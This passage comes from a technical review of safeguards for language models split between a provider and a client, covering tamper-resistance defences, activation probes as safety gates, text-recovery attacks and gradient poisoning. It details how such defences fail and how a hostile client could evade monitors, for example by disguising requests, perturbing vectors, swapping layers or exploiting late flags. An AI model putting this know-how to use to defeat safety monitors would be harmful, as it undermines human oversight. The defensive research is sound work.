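If the two gradients point in opposite directions, $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative and the harmless loss rises. SEAM therefore minimises the cosine similarity of the gradients. It adds a term that makes harmful answers less likely, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage, and another that preserves refusals:

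$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\cos(g_a, g_b).$$

Wang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mainly Llama-2-7B, against an attacker with full access to the weights. The models' harmfulness stayed low under weak attacks, and their general performance collapsed under strong ones.

The trap covers all the weights together, which is a problem in a split. The product $g_a \cdot g_b$ is a sum over every weight, so it divides into a part for the lower layers and a part for the client layers:

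$$g_a \cdot g_b = g_a^{\text{lower}} \cdot g_b^{\text{lower}} + g_a^{\text{client}} \cdot g_b^{\text{client}}.$$

SEAM makes the total negative. But when a client trains only its own layers, only the client part of that total matters, and it could be positive even when the total is negative. Harmful training would then not reduce ordinary performance. The client could also start from different layers that SEAM's training did not cover.

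Another reason self-destruction is a weaker threat in a split is that the client cannot damage the provider's layers and can keep a clean copy of its own for ordinary work. Ruining the copy it trains for an attack would still hinder the client, since a model that can't write coherent text can't write useful harmful text. SEAM might be adapted to a split by shaping the lower layers so that harmful training on their output degrades any client layers, but Wang and colleagues designed it for an attacker who starts from a known set of weights.

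### Later tests of these defences

Defences against tampering have repeatedly done well in their inventors' tests and badly in other people's. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, to address this. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched 40 combinations of training settings for the one that made the model most harmful, excluding any that cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, by more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

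Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was usually the most severe attack, with the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. The further training that turns a base model into a chat model seemed to make Qwen3 models somewhat harder to tamper with and Llama 3 models somewhat easier. The defences mostly failed, and every model, defended or not, had a worst-case score above 0.74.

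The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.85 on average under malicious attacks and 0.88 in the worst case. A version with CRL, a later extension of circuit breakers, scored 0.85 and 0.87. The published TAR model had a lower worst-case score, about 0.76, but it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The version with ordinary circuit breakers was among the models that generally showed no reduction in harmfulness.

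Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences from scratch on three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Four other defences, including CRL, changed the score by at most 0.04 on the two chat models. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left Llama models with almost no general knowledge, and harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

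The defences were more useful against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A hostile client would have no reason to stop at 64 steps, so the attack looks more like fine-tuning by a customer with a few harmful examples in otherwise legitimate data. Freezing the model's lower half already gives some protection in that case.

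Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple, well-known methods raised attack success rates against models protected by TAR or SEAM to between 16% and 96%. They propose a defence called ART, which developers can add to TAR or SEAM. It includes one of these attacks in the safety training and reduces the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20%. An attack that succeeds almost every time would still succeed in most attempts after a reduction of that size.

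In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a more recent review of research on fully open models, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) also judge that neither safety fine-tuning nor unlearning (training a finished model to lose particular knowledge) is robust. Kuo and colleagues suggest a reason. The safeguards they tested suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can still reach it.

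### Filtering the pretraining data

A model cannot reveal a fact that it never learned and cannot work out, so one safeguard is to remove dangerous text from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Some learned from ordinary data and others from data without text on dangerous areas of biology. They trained all the models with next-token prediction, so the safeguard affects every layer without a special loss.

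The filter works in two stages. A quick search first flags documents that contain two or more terms from a list of suspect words, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents pass this search. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and removes those it labels as being about the restricted subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

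O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what existing defences added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, whereas TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by about 11 points in its inventors' own tests.

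These results come from fairly small models without chat training, and the tests used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A larger model might also fill some of the gaps by reasoning from what it knows. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. They also note that the filtering used for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity and refusal. It's also unclear whether filtering can separate skills that attackers and defenders share, as in computer security.

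O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information that had been filtered out if it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

Filtering the training data suits a split model better than any of the other methods. It leaves the targeted knowledge out of the lower layers wherever the provider splits the model, so the client cannot extract it from them. A client that supplies the missing information in the prompt has to send it through the provider's layers as ordinary tokens, where the provider can run an input check that an open-weight developer cannot. The client could instead put the knowledge into its own layers, or get it from another model, and use the lower layers only for steps that look innocent.

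A limit on requests would also slow an attempt to retrain the client layers with the missing knowledge. At 50,000 hidden states a day, a client would need more than 16 years to collect states for 300 million different tokens of biology text, the amount that the filtered models withstood. But a refusal attack like the one by Lee and colleagues would need less than one day's quota.

### Safety training for skipped layers

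A client can skip layers as well as retrain them. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) studied a related problem in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Its 24-layer image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which a language model reads together with the user's text. The language model normally receives the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer. When Bachu and colleagues gave it an earlier layer's output instead, it answered harmful requests more often, even though the pictures were harmless.

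Their explanation is that safety training had covered only the usual vectors, and the language model did not behave as safely on unfamiliar ones. To fix this they adapted Clip-PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of answers with high reward but limits the size of each update. Let $\pi$ be the language model, $e_l$ the encoder's output at layer $l$, $x$ the text, $y$ the answer and $\hat A$ an estimate of how much better than expected that answer is. The algorithm minimises

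$$\mathbb E\big[\max\big(-K\hat A,\ -\text{clip}(K, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big], \qquad K = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid e_l, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid e_l, x)}.$$

The only change from the standard version is that $e_l$ comes from an intermediate layer. Bachu and colleagues tested the result on three sets of harmful requests, averaging over exits from all the encoder's layers:

| Test set | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
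|---|---|---|
| Custom prompts | 64.6% | 38.0% |
| Held-out red-team prompts | 50.6% | 10.5% |
| AdvBench requests with ordinary photographs | 62.7% | 42.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed almost the same, at 48.2% compared with 48.7%. The gains were largest on requests from the same family as the training data. More than a third of answers on the other two sets were still harmful.

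This method trains only the language model, which reads the output of a frozen image encoder. The skipped layers are in the encoder. In a split model, the client controls the layers that read the provider's output, so it could replace the ones that contain the safeguard. A provider could adapt the idea by training its lower layers so that refusal is already present at the cut, even if the client skips some of its own layers, but this would help only with careless clients.

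### What follows for a client limited to the upper layers

None of these studies tested an attacker who could change only the upper layers of a defended model, but their results allow some inferences about such an attacker.

An attacker with all the weights can choose to change only the final layers, so a safeguard that withstood every such attacker would also withstand a client whose layers had the original size and design. In practice, researchers try a limited number of attacks, and a given attack can do better with fewer layers to train, as Lee and colleagues found with Tulu. A client can also build a larger network than the one it received. Successful tests of these defences are therefore encouraging but not conclusive for a client that runs the final layers. The case is strongest for data filtering, because it keeps knowledge out of the model rather than adding an obstacle that a different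 attack might avoid.

The failures carry over less directly because the attacks in *TamperBench* could change the lower layers, where small attacks on ordinary models did the most damage. A defence that failed there might do better if the attacker could not change the layers that contain it. But most of these defences also train the upper layers, and a client would remove that part of the defence. Circuit breakers and RepNoise are the exceptions, since their inventors tested versions that left the upper layers out of the defence training. Only RepNoise's inventors tested such a version against fine-tuning attacks.

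TAR suggests how a provider might train for the actual threat. Write $\theta_f$ for the provider's weights and $\theta_g$ for the client's. The inner attacker would train only $\theta_g$, and the outer defender would change only $\theta_f$:

$$\min_{\theta_f}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb E_A\big[\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_f, A(\theta_g))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_f, \theta_g).$$

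The defender would look for lower layers whose output is useful for ordinary work but hard to turn to harmful purposes. Tamirisa and colleagues made TAR much more resistant to one attack by simulating that attack during training, so simulating attacks on the client layers might help too. A convincing experiment would have to include simulated attackers who use fresh and larger networks as well as the original client layers.

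A first test could use the protected models already published for several defences, including TAR and circuit breakers. Researchers could freeze the lower layers of these models up to various depths and run the *TamperBench* attacks on the remaining layers. If the defended models resisted the attacks no better than ordinary models with the same layers frozen, a provider would have little reason to use the defence.

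A split provider can also try to fix a flaw by replacing the lower layers on its own servers, an advantage that no test of open-weight models measures. Zingg and colleagues point out that developers have no simple and robust way to patch a flaw in a language model, and that a lasting repair would probably require retraining. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore even a successful repair. But if a split provider replaced the lower layers, a client that had trained an attack on the old hidden states would have to collect new ones and might have to train again. Honest customers with fine-tuned layers would face the same work.

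## Experiments on monitoring from the provider's layers

A provider that withholds hidden states in response to harmful requests needs a gate that recognises those requests before the states are sent. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters does not rule out a gate that reads hidden states, and AI companies have tested probes that do this on hosted models. Those companies ran every layer and sent users only text. When the user runs the final layers, the provider can probe only the earlier layers, and the user's machine has each token before the provider does.

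### How a probe scores each token

The simplest probe computes a weighted sum. Write $\psi_t$ for the hidden states at token $t$, from one layer or from several layers joined into one long vector. With learned weights $W$ and a learned constant $b$, the estimated probability of harm is

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The gate closes when the score passes a threshold. Computing the score takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in $\psi_t$, so a probe on $L$ layers of width $d$ takes about $2Ld$ operations per token. For Mistral 7B with a cut after layer 24, that is $2 \times 24 \times 4{,}096$, or about 197,000. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 40,000 times as many.

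In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude models to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe had to score every token as it arrived, but each training label covered a whole exchange. A harmless paragraph that opened both a harmful and a harmless exchange would therefore get both labels, and ordinary training would push its score towards one half. The team averaged the probe's output $z_t$ over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. They also weighted each token's training error in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the average and $\tau$ a constant, which gives harmless openings little weight but still heavily penalises confident false alarms.

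In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built the Iris Cyber Probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe replaces the weighted sum with a small recurrent network that carries a summary of the conversation from token to token, so each score also reflects earlier messages. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and takes about 690,000 operations per token.

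In a split, the provider's machine would compute both the hidden state and the score, so a client could change the score only by sending different text. A client searching for text that passes the gate has to send each attempt to the provider, which leaves a record there.

A client could avoid some of that exposure by practising on a related open-weight model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on base models in four families stayed about as accurate on two models derived from each, even though the direction that signals harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees. If the provider built its model from a published base, the client could therefore train a rough copy of the gate. The result also helps a provider that updates its lower layers, because an old probe may still work on the new ones.

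### What a probe loses without the upper layers

Cunningham and colleagues tested how much a probe's accuracy depends on the number of layers it reads. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons information from a protected model, and set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. When the probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

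This is a disadvantage for a split provider, whose probes can never read every layer. The size of the disadvantage is unclear because the comparison concerns how many layers the probes read, not whether those layers are in the lower part of the network. The team acknowledges that the 1.4% may understate the attackers' success, because they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point while the model was writing.

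How well a probe detects harmful text also depends on which layer it reads. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best probes were on layers in the middle of the network, with an F1 of about 79%. A classifier that combined all the layers reached 86.7%. A provider with a cut above the middle would keep the best single layers but lose part of the gain from combining all the layers.

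Results for the earliest layers vary. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports probe accuracy of 76% in shallow layers and up to 93% in later ones. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high accuracy at most depths of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a dip at layer 2. Khatri (2026) trained toxicity probes on the 12-layer GPT-2 for *Undercurrent*, which describes his software for running probes on live models. The probes ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 82% of the time at layer 0 and 85% of the time at layers 3 and 11.

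A probe that scores well at an early layer may have learned only which words are suspicious. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, the probes' average accuracy fell from about 90% to between 60% and 65% on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. They lost much of that lead on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

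Researchers who select only a few layers usually choose middle or somewhat later ones. *UpSafe°C* (2025) found the signals of harm concentrated in a small number of intermediate layers, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) places its probes about two thirds of the way up three recent models. The Iris probe reads the input to Beam's block 26, counting from zero. Alfano and colleagues also tried blocks 23 and 30, but none before 23, and they do not give Beam's total number of blocks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) is an exception, with probes that read only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In a split model, the client runs that layer, so the provider could not use those probes.

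On this evidence, a provider can train a useful probe on its own layers if the model is cut at two thirds of its depth, and probably if it is cut at half. If the cut is at a quarter, the probe might detect little more than vocabulary. No study has compared the same production probe at these three depths.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model answer in coded language, which looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. They then reduced the compute required by screening all traffic with a lightweight first stage and sending only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier.

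In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second is a separate language model that reads the text. For the exchanges that reach it, the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Paid attackers tried to find a single method that would get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

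| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Two stages, both language models | 5 | 569,000 | 28% |
| Probe, then language model | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions. In a December 2025 trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original version of the safeguard. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

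The evidence that costs fell is much stronger than the evidence that security improved. At the rate for the third system in the table, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is no evidence of an improvement. Even at the oldest system's rate, the average would have been only 3.7.

When users run the final layers, a provider could still run both stages, the probe and the language model, on the prompt and the fed-back tokens. The probe could not read activations from the upper layers, though, and the language model would judge an answer that the client may have altered. The paid attackers had to overcome Claude's trained refusals as well as the classifiers, whereas a client can remove refusal from its own layers and concentrate on evading the classifiers.

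### Google's probes on prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the design closest to a split gate. The team trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer, halfway up the model, and classify only the prompt. A provider whose cut is at or above half depth could run such a probe unchanged and use the result to decide whether to release any hidden state. The team did not test earlier layers or flagging partway through an answer.

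The table compares the probe they selected for further study with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Error counted | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
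| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

A linear probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt, and the harmful part made up very little of the text. The team instead selected a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score. They trained it only on short text because training on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

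The most worrying result for a split provider is that the probe missed more than two fifths of the harmful requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. An automated check had confirmed that Gemini's replies to these requests were still harmful. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google still found some of their probes useful enough to deploy in Gemini. Passing the cases where the probe was uncertain, about 8% of prompts, to a language model reduced the overall error further, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

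### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues monitored whole sessions in which a model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results. They divided each session into segments, such as one request or one action, and had a language model label each one harmful or harmless. They then trained the probe on more than a million labelled segments. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then compared the monitors on 6,282 new sessions.

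The probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, but it also flagged more of the harmless segments (10.8% compared with 7.2%). The difference in detection was much smaller for whole sessions. The probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions and the text monitor 92.6%, with similar false alarm rates, so if one flag ends a session, the two monitors would end almost the same number of harmful sessions.

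The probe's main advantage is in locating the harm within a session, which a provider must do to stop an answer in time. But its first flag often came late. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, that flag came before the first harmful segment in 279, within it in 1,586 and after it in 795. The probe never flagged the other 168. In the 795 sessions flagged late, more than a quarter of the total, the client would have received a whole harmful segment before the first flag, except where that segment was the client's own request.

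The false alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of work. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. For short, isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe under a strict limit on false alarms, so a provider might want both kinds of monitor at the start of a conversation.

### Flags that come after the client has read the text

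Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Of 15,507 attacks on Beam, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The probe flagged all but 87 of these by the end of the response, which would cut the success rate to 0.56%.

The probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before the answer began and 24 during it. In a split, a client would already have read part of the answer when those 24 flags came. Counting only the early flags leaves 111 successes, or 0.72%. The late flags make little difference here because the probe could usually detect an attack from the request alone. If some early flags came while the model was reasoning, a client would have read that reasoning too.

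Neither percentage describes a hostile client, because Beam's own safeguards defeated most of the 15,507 attacks. A client that had trained away refusal would have a much higher success rate before the probe was applied. A better guide is the share of successful attacks that the probe missed before the answer, which was 111 of 1,282, or about 9%. A client that asked plainly might be easier to catch than Shade, but one that adapted to the gate would be harder, because Shade had no feedback from the probe. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attack was never flagged.

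Tests of detection during an answer can be even more lenient. Jiao and colleagues scored their classifier at the end of the harmful passage and at points up to 256 tokens later. They counted detection at the end of the passage as timely, but a client running the final layers would already have the whole passage by then.

A small example shows how many tokens escape. Suppose each harmless token has a raw score of −4 and each harmful one a score of 4, and the gate closes when the average over the last 16 tokens reaches 2. After $k$ harmful tokens the average is

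$$\frac{4k - 4(16-k)}{16} = \frac{k-8}{2},$$

which reaches 2 at $k = 12$. If the provider scores each hidden state before sending it, the client has 12 harmful tokens when the gate closes. If the provider sends states without waiting and stops three steps late, the client has 15. That is 3% of a 500-token set of instructions, but all of a one-line answer. A shorter average would close the gate sooner, at the price of more false alarms from isolated tokens. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with a window of about 16 tokens.

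Ordinary serving software can stop a response too late. Khatri explains that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, processes many users' requests together and checks for cancelled ones only between steps, so at least one extra token gets out after a flag, and a few more do under heavy load. A split provider can avoid this by holding each state until its score arrives. The wait would be short, since Khatri measured about 0.16 milliseconds per score for a small neural-network probe on a laptop processor, while each token in the Mistral 7B split took about 120 milliseconds. When Alfano and colleagues made delivery wait for the score, output at 64 simultaneous users fell by 0.6% with an extra graphics card for the probe and by 4.8% without one.

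The provider must also decide what happens when the probe crashes or runs late. Khatri's software can end the request in that case, which suits a safety gate better than letting the answer continue. The provider faces the same choice about whether to keep sending states while a slower second-stage classifier runs. If the classifier takes a second, continuing lets the user generate about eight more tokens at the speed of the Mistral split. Pausing prevents this but delays some honest customers.

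### Disguised requests and unreadable tokens

A client can also try to keep the gate from detecting the harm, either by disguising the request or by feeding back tokens that a text classifier cannot interpret. Disguise reduces the model's ability because it must work in an awkward form. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two disguise methods that attackers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. In a split, the client could also train its own layers to work with a disguise, which might recover some of the lost ability.

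If the lower layers decode a disguised request, their hidden states may reveal it to the provider better than the text does. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Youstra and co-authors in which probes defended against encoded text better than language models did. On Anthropic's attack data, the errors of a probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, so using a probe with a text classifier catches more attacks.

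No published experiment has tested a client that feeds back one text while showing the user another. The provider could refuse to continue whenever it cannot interpret the tokens a client feeds back, but this would also cut off some honest customers, such as those who use unusual data formats or languages that the classifier handles badly.

### Stopping answers, keeping logs and closing accounts

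A gate that misses some requests can still be useful, because the provider can act on repeated flags. It can stop an answer partway, review the account's earlier sessions, or throttle or close the account. The studies above score individual conversations, so they don't measure the effect of these steps.

Suppose the gate wrongly flags 0.05% of honest exchanges and catches 91% of harmful ones. An honest account with 1,000 exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so closing accounts after a single flag would be unfair. If the provider waits for three flags, only 1.4% of such accounts reach the limit. A hostile account that makes only harmful requests would get an average of about 0.3 requests through before its third flag.

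These figures assume that requests are independent, which makes the provider's monitoring look more effective than it would be. A disguise that works once will probably work again, and an honest security researcher will keep triggering the same false alarm. The Gemini probe wrongly flags 6.7% of harmless security questions, so a researcher would collect three flags in about 45 questions. The provider would need human review, or separate rules for customers whose work it has checked.

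The provider can also use logs to detect a project that a client has split into harmless-looking questions, which a gate that judges one conversation at a time would miss. It can rerun logged prompts through the lower layers months later and apply a better probe to find accounts that an earlier gate missed.

A rate limit alone does little against a careful attacker. In a test by Alfano and colleagues, an automated attacker got Beam to comply with half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each. At 1,000 tokens per query, 30 queries would fit within a daily quota of 50,000 hidden states. Limiting flags per account would stop more of these searches than limiting tokens, but only if the provider's identity checks make it hard for the attacker to open another account.

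## Attacks on split models that recover text, poison training or copy layers

In most published attacks on split models, the server tries to recover an honest client's private text. A provider concerned about misuse has to read this literature with the client as the potential attacker. If the client sends vectors instead of tokens, the provider can use text recovery to monitor the client. Poisoning, in which one participant corrupts a shared training run, lets a client change layers that it cannot edit directly.

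Copying the lower layers is the most serious of these attacks for a provider. A client that rebuilt them on its own machine would not need the provider, so gates, logs, rate limits and account closure would no longer restrain it.

### Recovering text from hidden states

Fan and Wang developed an attack called ActInv for a server that has an exact copy of the client's layers, $f_C$, including the embedding table. The server receives the hidden states $h$ and searches for a text that would produce them. There are too many possible texts to try one by one, so ActInv starts with random vectors in place of the token embeddings and adjusts them by gradient descent:

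$$\hat e = \arg\min_{e}\ \text{distance}\big(f_C(e),\,h\big).$$

It then replaces each vector in $\hat e$ with the nearest entry in the embedding table, which gives one token per position.

The tests covered ten models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and the client ran the first five layers of each. The prompts were general questions and doctor-patient conversations. More than 99% of the reconstructed tokens were correct for the six Qwen3 models, and between 95% and 99% were correct for the four Falcon3 models. On shortened prompts, ActInv was as accurate as SipIt, the token-by-token method of Nikolaou and colleagues, and took 0.78 minutes per prompt, compared with 4.92 for SipIt.

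Simple defences did little to stop ActInv. On Qwen3-0.6B, Fan and Wang set the smallest 70% of the numbers in each vector to zero, and the attack still got 70% of the tokens right for general questions and 84% for medical ones. Random noise strong enough to stop the attack on this model also ruined the model's answers. Giving the client more layers helped somewhat. With half of the numbers set to zero, the share of correct tokens fell from nearly 100% when the client ran two layers to 78% when it ran seven.

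During training, the server also sends vectors back to the client. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much an attacker can learn from these vectors. They split GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, after its sixth layer, so that the client ran the lower half and the server ran the upper half. For each hidden state it received, the server returned a gradient, a vector that describes how a small change in that hidden state would change the training error. The attacker could read this traffic but could not see the text or the server's layers.

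The attack first uses public text to fit a linear map from hidden states to token embeddings, then uses this map to list 32 likely tokens at each position. It builds the text from left to right, keeping the two partial texts whose recomputed hidden states best match the observed ones. A second version takes half its candidates from the gradients. The training error at each position depends on how well the model predicted the next token, so each gradient contains a hint of what that token was.

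Politis and Pappas ran both versions on 256 passages of 32 tokens each, using ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-2.

| Attacker's copy of the client's layers | Tokens recovered: hidden states only | Tokens recovered: with gradients | Whole passages recovered: hidden states only | Whole passages recovered: with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| Client's fine-tuned version | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

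Raising token recovery from 94.20% to 97.38% nearly tripled the number of perfectly recovered passages, because a single wrong token makes a passage imperfect. If errors were independent, the lower rate would recover about 15% of 32-token passages perfectly ($0.942^{32}$), and the higher rate about 43%. When the attacker used gradients from the wrong passages, token recovery was only 93.9%, so the gain came from the information in the gradients.

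The percentages depend heavily on the text. A simpler version of the attack recovered every token of some artificial clinical notes written from templates, but only 65% of the tokens in code and 63% in Wikipedia text.

### Text recovery as a way to monitor clients

A provider that runs the lowest layers receives tokens, so it can already read the text. In a U-shaped split it receives vectors, and the same technique would let it recover the text of requests and check it with an ordinary text classifier. The customer would then lose the privacy that the U-shape is meant to provide.

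The check would also be slow, since ActInv took about seven minutes per prompt on Qwen3-8B with one consumer graphics card. A provider could run it for occasional audits, but not before each answer. A probe applied directly to the vectors would be much faster and would not reveal the customer's exact words.

Text recovery assumes that the client runs the expected first layers. ActInv tests each guess by passing it through $f_C$, and the injectivity theorem guarantees that different texts give different vectors only when they pass through the same network. If the client replaces $f_C$ with other layers, the provider may recover the wrong text or nothing readable. The client's choice of layers is limited because the provider's middle layers work only on vectors similar to those they were trained on, but the client can still hide a good deal within that limit.

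Ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to hide much of a client's text. In the GPT-2 experiment, an attacker with the published layers recovered nearly as many tokens as one with the client's fine-tuned layers, but those clients were not trying to hide anything. Fan and Wang also designed a defence, PriPert, which makes small changes to the vectors, chosen to mislead the reconstruction while preserving the answer. In one example, the recovered prompt was gibberish, but the model still answered the original question sensibly. A hostile client could use the same method to keep a provider from reading its requests.

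The provider could at least tell when recovery had failed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports an attack on GPT-2 that recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. The attack passes each recovered token back through the model and adds up the mismatches with the observed vectors. By the end of a prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by a factor of about ten billion. A provider could therefore refuse vectors that it cannot match to any text, but doing so would also shut out honest clients who had fine-tuned their first layers or added noise for privacy.

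Some attacks do not need the client's weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes one that trains a separate model to turn hidden states into text. The attacker must first collect hidden states for texts it already knows, and a hostile client has no reason to supply accurate ones.

### How a client's gradients reach the provider's layers

If a customer fine-tunes only the client layers, nothing it does changes $f$. Some split systems train both sides together, and then the client sends gradients to the provider. Suppose the client runs the final layers and computes the training error $\mathcal L$. For each position $t$, it sends the provider the gradient $\delta_t = \partial \mathcal L/\partial h_t$, a vector as long as the hidden state. The provider then updates its own weights $\theta_f$ with a learning rate $\eta$:

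$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \theta_f}\right)^{\!\top}\delta_t .$$

The provider computes everything in this formula except $\delta_t$, which the client can choose freely. For example, a model might have a single weight $w = 3$, an input of 2 and a hidden state $h = 2w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a client that sends $\delta = 1$ lowers the weight to 2.8, and one that sends $\delta = -1$ raises it to 3.2. Either gradient could come from honest training on some task.

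If the client computes its gradients from harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the result is the same, by the chain rule, as fine-tuning the whole model on that data. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, freezing Llama's lower layers protected it against small amounts of harmful data, but the provider gives up that protection in this case.

A provider that runs the lowest layers can read the training text because it arrives as tokens. But a hostile client could evade an input check by sending harmless text with gradients computed for another purpose. In a U-shaped split, the provider sees neither the text nor the training error.

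### Planting behaviour that other clients inherit

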